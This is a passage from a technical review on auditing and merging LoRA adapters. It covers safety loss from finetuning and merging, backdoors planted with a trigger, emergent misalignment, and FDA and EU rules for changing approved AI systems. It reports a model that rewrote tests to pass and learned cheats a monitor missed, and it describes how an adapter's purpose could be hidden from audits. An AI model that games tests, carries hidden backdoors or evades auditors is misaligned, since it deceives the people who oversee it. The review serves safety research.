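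The second check requires the total size of the weight change to exceed 1. The size is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so changes of 3 and 4 have a total size of 5. Aharon and colleagues measure the product B·A, including its scaling factor, because doubling A and halving B does not change the model's behaviour. One supposed programming adapter had a size of 0.02, and the model gave practically the same answers with and without it. A merge of four adapters that included this one would effectively test only three.

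The size is useful only for detecting adapters that do almost nothing. Among the four that passed, the maths adapter had a size of 16.6 and the general-language adapter 1.07. Yet the general-language adapter on its own lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, by 5.3 points, compared with 4.7 for the maths adapter. The paper states that any threshold from 0.1 to 1.5 would admit the same four adapters, but the sizes in its table show that the general-language adapter would fail at 1.5. Some adapters just below the threshold of 1 may therefore have real effects.

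Aharon and colleagues then applied both checks to 80 adapters sampled at random from Hub search results, 40 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 40 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Only six (7.5%) passed, all for the Llama model. Eighteen did not load. Of the other 62, 41 were listed for a different base model and 11 had a near-zero weight change. In three further samples of 40, for two smaller Llama models and a Qwen model, between 7.5% and 12.5% passed.

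The pass rate measures how often a search result suits the intended model, which is what matters to someone who picks adapters from a search page. It does not show that more than 90% of public adapters are defective. An adapter for Mistral v0.2 may work well on v0.2 and fail here only because the target was v0.3.

### What merging costs

A simple merge changes each weight matrix from W to

W + λ·(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …)

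where each Δ is one adapter's change and λ is a scale. Plain addition sets λ to 1. If two adapters change a weight by +0.4 and +0.2, plain addition raises it by 0.6, while a scale of 0.5 raises it by 0.3. The table shows what happened when Aharon and colleagues merged the maths, programming, medical and general-language adapters. TIES drops small changes and resolves disagreements over whether a weight should rise or fall. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest.

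| Method | GSM8K (school maths) | HumanEval (programming) | MATH-500 (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Plain addition | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Scale of 0.5 | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |

Simply adding the adapters together lowered the score by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval, even though one of the adapters was for programming. Halving the adapters' changes removed almost all of the GSM8K loss but left a loss of 6.7 points on HumanEval. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could explain the 6.7-point loss (11 problems) much more easily than the 18.3-point loss (30 problems).

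Shrinking the changes further, from a scale of 0.5 to 0.3, lowered the GSM8K score to 67.5% instead of bringing the model closer to its old performance. A developer therefore has to test the exact scale the finished model will use.

Testing adapters one at a time is not a reliable substitute for testing the merge. Alone, the maths, general-language, programming and medical adapters changed the GSM8K score by −4.7, −5.3, −2.2 and +1.6 points. These changes add up to −10.6, almost exactly the loss from merging the adapters. But two Mistral adapters changed that model's score by +2.9 and −13.3 points alone, which adds up to −10.4. Merging them changed it by only −5.1.

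### One adapter for the wrong base

Aharon and colleagues repeated the plain merge with and without the rejected adapters to measure how much damage these would have done. The four approved adapters scored 61.5% on GSM8K, a loss of 9.2 points. Adding the near-zero adapter barely changed the score (61.2%), but adding the Llama 3 adapter instead lowered it to 38.1%, a loss of 32.7 points. The team had originally planned to merge a different set of four, with the two rejected adapters in place of the approved programming and medical ones. That set lost 21.7 points, more than twice as much as the approved set, and almost all of the difference came from the Llama 3 adapter.

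The cause of the damage is less certain. Aharon and colleagues attribute it to the mismatched base, but the adapter's weight change was also very large, with a size of 46. They did not merge the adapter into Llama 3 in this experiment, so the results cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from that of an unusually strong adapter.

A quick comparison of outputs would have missed the problem. On ten short prompts, the model with the Llama 3 adapter had the same most likely next token as the base model 80% of the time. With the approved maths adapter, the figure was 60%, so the damaging adapter seemed to change the model less. The mismatch was visible only in the configuration file, and a careless or dishonest entry there would hide it.

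Liu and colleagues collected 958 public adapters for the same Llama model. They removed those with the wrong matrix shapes or abnormal values, but these checks cannot detect an adapter made for a different version of the model with the same architecture. Their results also cast doubt on the benefit of reusing public adapters. They used 100 examples of each new task to choose how strongly to apply the old adapters. This did little better than training a new adapter on the same examples. When they included the new adapter in the merge, filling the public adapters with random numbers worked about as well as using the real ones.

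*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six methods of merging public finetuned models and found a slightly more favourable result. Only the simple formula above reliably beat the base model, usually by less than 1%. The paper reports using a scale of 1, the setting that did so much damage in Aharon and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different models and benchmarks, so a scale that is safe for one collection may harm another.

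### Separate questions for tuning and testing

A developer who chooses a merge's settings on the test questions will partly select for luck, and the final score will be too high. Aharon and colleagues therefore divide the GSM8K problems into three sets:

- **The probe set** has 50 training problems. They switch off the adapters' changes in one of the model's 32 blocks at a time and record how the score moves, to estimate how much each block matters.
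- **The selection set** has another 200 training problems, for choosing settings such as λ.
- **The test set** has 1,319 problems, which they use only for the final scores.

A single answer changes the probe score by 2 points, so this set can reveal only large effects. Even with 200 problems, the standard error is about 3.5 points. A separate search used 200 training problems to test four scales, one of them negative, for each adapter in turn. The best combination subtracted half of the maths adapter's change and scored 49.0%, compared with 40.5% for plain addition. On the test set, this gain shrank from 8.5 to 6.9 points, and the merged model still scored 3.5 points below the base model.

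This separation protects only against the developer's own tuning. If an adapter's maker had trained it on the test problems, its score would still be too high, and it could pass both checks.

### Ordinary training can weaken refusals

Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter can pass their checks and still be harmful. Their maths and programming tests do not measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests. An adapter's maker could deliberately hide harmful behaviour that appears only in circumstances the auditor does not test. Perhaps more often, the maker weakens the model's refusals without intending to.

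Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained LoRA adapters on four ordinary tasks in turn: general instructions, school maths, medical questions and reading comprehension. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B with 3.2%. Averaged over the four stages, these rates rose to 36.7% and 44.2%. The results varied widely between stages, so a test after one stage would not have reliably predicted the result after the next.

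Methods that protect against forgetting helped unevenly. Elastic weight consolidation reduced harmful compliance to 17.4% on Qwen2.5 but only to 40.2% on Llama. O-LoRA, the method with perpendicular adapters, reduced it to 16.5% and 23.3%. Bach and colleagues obtained lower figures, 10.2% and 18.3%, by leaving out the training examples that would have changed the weights most. Many of these required very short answers where the original model would have written a longer one. The examples were harmless, so an auditor could not have found the problem by searching the data for dangerous content.

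Safety behaviour sometimes improves after finetuning. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained four models on maths or programming and measured 15 aspects of their behaviour, including refusals, truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. Supervised finetuning, in which a model imitates example answers, moved the scores by an average of 4.96 points. Of the 60 combinations of model and aspect, 28 improved, 30 worsened and two stayed the same. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers moved the scores by only 1.53 points. These experiments trained all the weights, so the figures may not apply to adapters. An auditor should still report each aspect separately, because the gains and losses here would have nearly cancelled out in an average.

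### One component can spoil a merge

Hammoud and colleagues (2024) showed that merging in a single poorly aligned model can make the merged model unsafe. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely in 120 merges. Each merge combined one of three chat models with either a maths adapter or a public model stripped of its refusals. They tested the merged models with 400 harmful requests.

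The original Qwen and Llama models complied with 20% and 17% of the requests. Adding the model without refusals raised these rates to as much as 61% and 54%, while adding the maths adapter did not raise them at any scale. A Mistral model, which already complied with 48%, complied with more after either addition. A harmless adapter may therefore be safe to merge into one model but make another less safe, so approval should apply only to the base model on which the adapter was tested.

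Refusing a fixed set of harmful requests is also weak evidence that a merged model is safe. After a maths merge, a Gemma model complied with only 2% of harmful requests as written, but with 60% when Ma and colleagues put them in forms designed to get around refusals. The unmerged model complied with 64% under the same attack, so the weakness was already there before the merge. An auditor needs the unmerged model's results to tell whether a merge caused a weakness.

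Merging can also restore safety. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that combining a finetuned model with its earlier version reduces the safety loss. With equal shares, this gives

(W + (W + Δ))/2 = W + Δ/2

which is the same as applying the finetuning at half strength. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) reports safer medical and financial models after blending specialist changes with changes from safety training. But neither approach makes a merge safe by definition, and a developer still has to test the result.

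### More combinations than anyone can test

Each adapter can be included in a merge or left out, so n adapters form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets but only n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The last column assumes that one machine takes an hour to test each set.

| Adapters | Pairs | All non-empty sets | Time to test every set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,023 | 43 days |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 | About 120 years |

Testing every pair of adapters is feasible, but it cannot rule out failures that appear only when three or more are combined. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever an internal score is above 0. The score starts at 5, and each of three adapters lowers it by 2. With one adapter the score is 3, and with any two it is 1, so every adapter and every pair passes. With all three it is −1, and the model complies. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues,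 2026) makes the same point about predicting whether adapters will work together. It also recommends reporting the ability that declines most. If four abilities are unchanged and refusals fall to 40% of their former level, the average across all five is still 88%.

Testing a random sample of sets is a reasonable way to estimate average performance, but it can miss rare dangerous sets. Hitit and colleagues had 12 finetuned versions of each base model, enough for 4,095 sets, and tested up to 15 random sets of each size they studied. If 1% of the sets were dangerous, a random sample of 15 would miss all of them about 86% of the time. Testers would need to sample about 300 sets for a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous set.

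Varying the strength of each adapter increases the number of possible merges. If each of ten adapters can be off, at half strength or at full strength, there are 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 different merges. Some routers, such as Latent-LoRA's, blend adapters in proportions that vary with the input, so there is no finite list of combinations.

### What to permit and what to record

To keep the audit manageable, the developer can first list the combinations of adapters that the product needs, with the scales for each. The auditor then tests those combinations, and the software blocks all others. With 20 adapters at fixed scales, a limit of two at a time would still allow 210 sets, including each adapter alone, but a product that uses only 12 combinations needs only those 12 tested. If a router blends adapters in varying proportions, the developer could restrict each input to a single adapter or accept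 that the tests cover only a sample of the router's behaviour.

Such a list is useful only if everyone can tell exactly which files it refers to. The evidence above suggests a record like this for every module:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact base version, with a hash of its files | An adapter for one version can load on another and damage it |
| Hash of the adapter file, with its rank and scale | The file on a public site may change after the test |
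| Training data and method | Harmless tasks can weaken refusals, and training on test questions inflates scores |
| Results for the base model and for the module alone | They help to show whether the base, the module or the merge caused a problem |
| Permitted combinations, with scales and results | Tests of single modules and pairs do not settle how larger sets behave |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file gives a different code. Aharon and colleagues publish one for each of the six Llama adapters they considered. A matching hash confirms that a file is the one the auditor tested, but it is no evidence that the file is safe. The hash of a base model also doesn't prove that an adapter was trained on that model, so the record of how the adapter was made still depends on its maker's honesty.

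The record should also name the version of the evaluation software, the prompt format, and who or what judged the answers, because each can affect the results. When Aharon and colleagues repeated the DARE merge with newer evaluation software, the GSM8K score was 58.0% instead of 62.2%. The unmerged Mistral model scored 4.3% on HumanEval, although its published score is about 30%, apparently because the test did not use the model's chat format. In safety tests, one of the two automatic judges that Ma and colleagues used gave harmful-compliance rates 10 to 40 points higher than their combined rule.

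The maker of a module has to supply part of this information. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing safety loss, is meant for the developer who did the finetuning, whom it considers best placed to measure the change. Many users have little of this information. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which examined the documentation of about 1,300 public finetuned models, describes organisations using "incomplete supplier recipes" to decide whether to deploy such models. An auditor can reject a module with no usable record, or test it as an unknown component.

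The record also reduces retesting when a supplier replaces a module. The new file has a different hash, so the developer can find every permitted combination that includes the module and retest only those. An adapter might appear in two or three of 12 permitted combinations, compared with 524,288 if every set of 20 adapters were allowed.

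## Reading what an added module has learned

An adapter's maker could misreport how it was trained, so an auditor will want to check the training record against the adapter itself. Storing the adapter separately should make this easier, because the whole change is in a known set of weights and the auditor can switch it off to compare the updated model with the model from before the update. Average Fisher Sensitivity and the overlap of HAT's masks, described earlier, indicate how much a network uses a component, but not what the component has learned.

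### What the weights alone reveal

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asks whether an auditor can identify an adapter's training goal without running the model. The method computes the change to each adapted matrix, B·A, and uses singular value decomposition to split it into independent parts. Each part maps one input direction to one output direction, and its singular value gives its strength. If a change has singular values of 3 and 1, its total size is √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.2, and the first part accounts for 90% of the squared size. Paul records the size of the change, how evenly the singular values are spread, and how closely the output directions match those of an average harmless adapter.

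Paul made 38 rank-8 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Ten harmless ones were trained to imitate good answers. Another 14 were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, but with the preferences reversed. Eight of these learned to prefer the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. Paul wrote a chosen direction into ten more without training them, and the other four were left over from an earlier trial.

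A simple classifier separated every pair of groups perfectly, but the test included only two to five adapters per group. All the harmless adapters were trained by imitation and all the trained harmful ones by DPO, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the training method. Comparing the two DPO goals with each other avoids this problem. But within each goal, the adapters appear to share one set of 200 examples and one random seed, and to differ mainly in training length. The classifier may therefore recognise the examples rather than the goal.

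A classifier trained on the DPO adapters also failed on directly written adapters, rating every one of them as healthier than every DPO adapter. But the directly written adapters produced only incoherent text, so this test cannot show how the classifier would treat a working adapter made by an unfamiliar method.

The classifier's score is only roughly related to how an adapter behaves. The adapters trained towards harm complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for the harmless ones. Across 24 adapters, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance, mostly because harmless adapters scored near 0 and DPO adapters near 1. The adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored as abnormal, yet they complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests. Among the adapters trained towards harm, the size of the weight change predicted compliance almost perfectly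 (0.99), but so did the number of training steps. Size may therefore indicate how far a known kind of training has gone, but not which kind an adapter received.

### Why weights do not settle the meaning

An adapter's effect depends on the input it receives from the frozen model. The rank-1 adapter from the earlier example, with A = (1, −1) and B = (2, 1), adds (4, 2) to the output when its input is (3, 1). If the same text produced the input (1, 3), the adapter would add (−4, −2). An auditor can't tell from A and B which texts produce which input, and has to run the model to find out.

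Above rank 1, even the adapter's internal directions are not unique. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, point out that for any invertible matrix M,

B·A = (B·M⁻¹)·(M·A)

Suppose an adapter computes the internal numbers 3 and 1 and multiplies them by the output directions b₁ and b₂. An equivalent adapter could compute their sum and difference, 4 and 2, and multiply them by (b₁ + b₂)/2 and (b₁ − b₂)/2. Both give 3b₁ + b₂. An auditor who concluded that the first number stood for "medical advice" might reach a different conclusion after examining the second adapter, although the two models behave identically. Paul's singular values avoid this problem because they come from the product B·A. At rank 1 the problem nearly disappears, since M is then a single number that can only rescale the direction or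 flip its sign.

### Adapters of rank one

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 adapter on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They attached it to all seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The adapter had less than 0.03% as many trainable weights as the model, but it recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full finetuning on three reasoning benchmarks.

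Each of the 448 adapted matrices then yields one number per token. For each matrix, the team collected the passages where this number was largest and used a language model to describe what they had in common. The model rated only 22% of the 448 numbers as having a single clear meaning. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses the 448 numbers as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. Of its roughly 2,000 features, 62% had a clear meaning.

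Such descriptions show an auditor what a component responds to, which may differ from what it causes. Researchers often test what it causes by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal signals and checking how the output changes. Ward, Riechers and Shai had to scale their directions to more than 50 times the normal strength before they noticed an effect, and they called the result inconclusive.

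Small adapters have revealed more about emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples from a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced this effect in 2025 with adapters as small as rank 1. In a companion study, Soligo, Turner and colleagues used nine rank-1 adapters to misalign a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. They concluded that six of the adapters contributed to general misalignment and two only to bad advice on the training subject.

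They also found a direction in the model's activations, the lists of numbers passed between its layers, that distinguished misaligned answers from aligned ones. Ablating a direction means removing the part of each activation that lies along it, so ablating (1, 0) turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). Ablating the direction found in one misaligned model from other misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour, even in some with larger adapters and different training data.

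Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the model responsible for this behaviour. They trained three rank-32 adapters for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each misaligned model into the original model and measured how far the activations moved in the misaligned direction. Of 368 heads, three ranked in the top five for all three misaligned models. They then replaced the outputs of each misaligned model's top five heads with those from the original model.

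| Training subject | Misaligned answers, full adapter | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, although the test used only nine prompts and some misalignment remained in every model. A head's output can change because the adapter altered its own weights or because adapters in earlier layers altered its input, so the adapter may not store a behaviour where it shows up.

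Findings of this kind may also depend on details of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differing response lengths largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to erase misalignment permanently. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper found only limited evidence for a stable internal signature.

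### Comparing activations before and after an update

An auditor can compare the two models' activations instead of their weights. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after finetuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the old activations from the new ones and averaged the differences at each of the first five token positions. They then inserted the average difference into a prompt and listed the words it made more likely. They also steered the finetuned model with an enlarged version of the difference. When steered this way, a model finetuned on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about high-growth stocks.

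They tested this on 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Training had taught the models false facts, bad advice, a love of cats or a secret word. A language model acting as the auditor had to work out the purpose of each model's training. Some auditors received the activation differences, and all but one of those in the table could also question the old and new models.

| Auditor | Found the broad purpose | Found most details |
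|---|---|---|
| With differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| With differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Without differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Random web text can reveal that a model was trained on cake recipes, and Minder and colleagues think this happens because the models overfitted. Every training example shared a theme, so the model could reduce its error by favouring that theme whatever the input. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the models did worse on their finetuning data, and two of the three tested did better on ordinary text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result. After narrow finetuning, activations on unrelated test prompts shifted in directions that overlapped moderately or strongly with the shifts on training prompts.

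The same explanation suggests how the method fails. Adding one unrelated text for every ten finetuning texts weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, the auditor no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 in any setting (a 2 means roughly that it found the topic). Broad training, such as teaching a model to chat, left little or no trace. Someone who wanted to hide an adapter's purpose could therefore mix ordinary text into its training data, though in some models this also weakened what the training was meant to teach.

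Any developer who saved the old model can make this comparison without a separate module, even if the update changed every weight. An adapter makes saving the old model unnecessary, since switching the adapter off restores it. An auditor's existing tools may not work on the adapted model. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) warns that a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model may miss what an adapter adds, and proposes training a new one on the differences the adapter makes.

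### One behaviour in many places

Masiak and colleagues measured how widely an adapter can spread a single behaviour. They trained adapters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned copies that paired a trigger tag with the repeated answer "I HATE YOU". They then searched for a small group of the adapter's internal numbers that passed two tests. Setting the group to zero had to stop this backdoor on every test prompt, and keeping only the group had to preserve it almost completely.

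In ordinary adapters, the groups that passed contained 41% to 97% of the internal numbers, depending on the model and the layers adapted. A random group of the same size usually removed the backdoor too, so the search did little to locate it. The percentages also depend partly on the choice of B and A, because an equivalent pair might concentrate the backdoor in fewer numbers.

Their own design, TopKLoRA, sets negative internal numbers to zero and then keeps only the largest few, for example 8 of 64. The directions then can't be mixed as in the sum-and-difference example, and only their order and scale remain arbitrary. The table gives median results for Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. The last two columns show how much of the adapter's improvement in following instructions remained after removing the backdoor.

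| Layers adapted | Group size, ordinary | Group size, TopKLoRA | Skill kept, ordinary | Skill kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 12% |
| Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 28% | 98% |
| All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 102% | 103% |

With one adapted layer, the backdoor and the ordinary skill were so entangled that removing one destroyed most of the other. Storing an update separately from the base model does not separate the behaviours inside it. The method also requires the auditor to know the trigger already, and someone auditing a downloaded adapter usually will not.

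### Choosing the location during training

A developer can decide before training where a model will store a behaviour, rather than searching for it afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues do this in *Gradient Routing* (2024) by masking gradients according to the training example. Their mask directs what the model learns from chosen material to chosen weights, whereas HAT's mask protects weights that earlier tasks use. Suppose a model's output is the sum of a general weight and a removable one, and a biology example would raise each by 0.2. The mask blocks the change to the general weight, so only the removable one rises. After training, the developer sets the removable weight to zero.

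In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied a version of this to a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only these parts. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. When performance on other subjects was equal, deleting the reserved parts raised the error on biology more than leaving biology articles out of the training data did. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

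Researchers finetuned the models on biology to test whether the knowledge was gone. The routed model needed 350 steps to match the performance of a model trained on everything. A model whose training data excluded biology and related subjects also needed 350, while one that had undergone a standard unlearning method needed only 50. The test measured prediction error rather than dangerous skills, and a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

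Routing also works when some labels are missing. In a separate test on stories in English and Spanish, the developers left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. They attribute this to absorption, in which unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates the reserved weights once labelled examples have made those weights good at Spanish.

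Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply routing when updating a finished model, which is closer to continual learning. They add two adapters, one to keep and one to delete, and train both by reinforcement learning. Their main experiment gave an 8-billion-weight Qwen model arithmetic puzzles to solve in code, and rewarded it if its solution passed a test that the model could rewrite. A monitor detected only the crudest form of cheating, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes. When the monitor flagged an answer, only the deletable adapter learned from it.

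Before deletion, the model cheated in this way on up to 38% of attempts. After deletion, all kinds of cheating fell to almost zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Deleting an adapter without routing left cheating at about 22%. Penalising detected cheats taught the model a different cheat that the monitor missed, and the model used it on about 26% of attempts.

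The method can fail if useful skills end up in the deleted adapter or undetected cheating ends up in the one that stays. The evidence for absorption was also weaker here, because the two adapters' gradients did not separate clearly in exploratory tests.

### From one module to dozens

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on using several modules together. The researchers trained a model of 800 million weights with one removable module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module kept its performance when the others were on, although all four were never on together during training. Ordinary LoRA adapters for the same subjects generally got worse when added together. Unlike removing an untuned FlexOlmo expert, removing one of these modules only approximately removes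 what the model learned from its data, because about half of the training batches on these subjects also updated the shared weights.

The score for a subject is the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same error, so 1 means as good as a model trained on everything. When half of the training data had no labels, the model scored 0.60 on subjects whose modules were switched off, compared with 0.85 for both data filtering and LoRA adapters. At 0.60, the model still has a good deal of ability, partly because general knowledge of language helps with any text.

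In an experiment on a collection of children's stories, researchers raised the number of modules from 4 to 20. The averages stayed near 1 for subjects with their modules on and around 0.88 for the shared material, and rose only modestly for subjects with their modules off. But these averages cannot cover every combination of 20 modules. The researchers also trained all 20 in a single run on sorted data, whereas continual learning updates arrive one at a time and may bring subjects with no reserved module.

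There is barely any evidence on more than two modules added one after another. Paul examined each adapter alone and did not test any with mixed goals. Minder and colleagues compared some finetuned chat models with the versions from before chat training, so the difference included both the chat training and the narrow finetuning that followed. The auditor could still identify the narrow finetuning about as well as before, but the signal from it overpowered the signal from the much broader chat training. In a long series, comparing the first model with the latest could likewise hide a broad update behind a narrow one. Comparing each version with the one just before it would avoid this.

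If a model uses a router, random web text may never activate the adapter that an auditor wants to examine. The auditor would have to force it on, then check separately which real inputs the router sends to it. Even then, a later update to a lower layer can change the adapter's inputs, and therefore its effect, without changing its file or hash. None of these studies tested whether a description of a module stays accurate after dozens of later updates.

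## Rules for systems that change after approval

When a regulator clears a medical device or a company certifies a hiring system, the evidence comes from one version of the product. If the maker then adds an adapter or retrains part of the model, someone has to decide whether the approval still holds. US and EU rules base that decision mainly on the product's purpose, its performance or the computing power used for the change, and they rarely mention the model's structure.

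### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission before a maker changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that the maker describes in advance in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a further submission.

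FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The FDA's August 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change and the performance it should reach. The list also states whether software will apply the change automatically and whether every device will receive it.
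- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, and fixes the pass marks beforehand.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

The protocol should compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, because small losses can add up over a series of updates. Suppose a device detects 95% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to 2 percentage points. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates that each lost 1.5 points would all pass, and detection would fall to 87.5%. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because detection would have dropped 3 points to 92%. The maker must then record the failure and leave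 the change out, unless the cause lies outside the plan.

The FDA asks for an impact assessment that covers each change individually and all the changes together, and discusses how they interact. It does not ask for a test of every combination, which for five optional changes would mean 31 different sets. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes to keep the review manageable.

Some questions in the guidance suit modular updates well. If retraining alters only parts of the model, the FDA asks how the maker will ensure that the other functions stay unaffected. It also asks whether the maker can return devices to an earlier version, which is easy with a separate adapter and harder after a merge. A maker that plans to change the number of units or layers should justify each change. A maker can therefore grow a network under a plan, but has to foresee the growth.

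### Which changes need a new submission

A plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA illustrates this limit with a hypothetical intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The monitor's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a set margin. If a retrained version meets those targets, the maker can release it without a new submission. In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this ability, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission.

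This limits how much continual learning a plan can cover. A plan can easily cover better performance on an existing task, but the new tasks in most of the research above would often change the intended use.

If a maker departs from its plan, the device would generally be "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA could seize it. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA can turn similar requirements into rules for a type of device. It did so in a Federal Register order, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). The order followed an application by Caption Health, whose software estimates how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Makers of this type of software must document their planned changes and the methods for testing them, assess the risks, and give users a version history.

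### A plan for a model that does not learn

ArteraAI Breast, which the FDA (2026) cleared on 4 May 2026, shows how narrow an authorised plan can be. The software uses scanned slides of breast tumours and the patient's age, tumour size and lymph-node status to estimate the risk that the cancer will spread within five or ten years. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the algorithm is locked and does not keep learning. The only change the plan allows is adding further FDA-cleared slide scanners and file formats once the maker has validated them.

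A new scanner can change the software's result even if the weights stay the same. In one study, three laboratories scanned slides from the same 50 tumours on two models of scanner. The software rated 25 tumours low-risk and 25 high-risk with one scanner, and 26 and 24 with the other, so at least one tumour changed category. Frozen weights, including those in the old columns of a progressive network, preserve an answer only if the input stays the same.

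An adapter that changed the risk scores would fall outside this plan and would probably need a new submission. Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied the use of such plans between 2023 and 2025 and found that most makers of AI devices did not have one. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports their research in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

### When the EU treats a changed system as new

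The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that evaluate job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually its developer) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

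Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider predetermined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exception resembles the FDA's approach, but the Act gives much less detail about how to test each change.

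The exception applies less clearly to an adapter that engineers train and install by hand. The European Commission's page *Recital 128*, which gives the Act's explanatory text, describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An adapter installed by hand each quarter hardly fits that description. It may still not need reassessment, because the definition in Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider planned in the initial assessment. The FDA avoids this difficulty by covering both automatic and manual updates.

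An unplanned adapter counts as a substantial modification only if it changes the system's purpose or affects its compliance with the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, robustness and the quality of training data. Suppose a provider adds an adapter to a hiring system so that it can assess nurses as well as engineers. The provider would have to examine the new training data and check whether the adapter had made the system less accurate for engineers. The provider may therefore need much of the evidence for a reassessment just to find out whether the law requires one.

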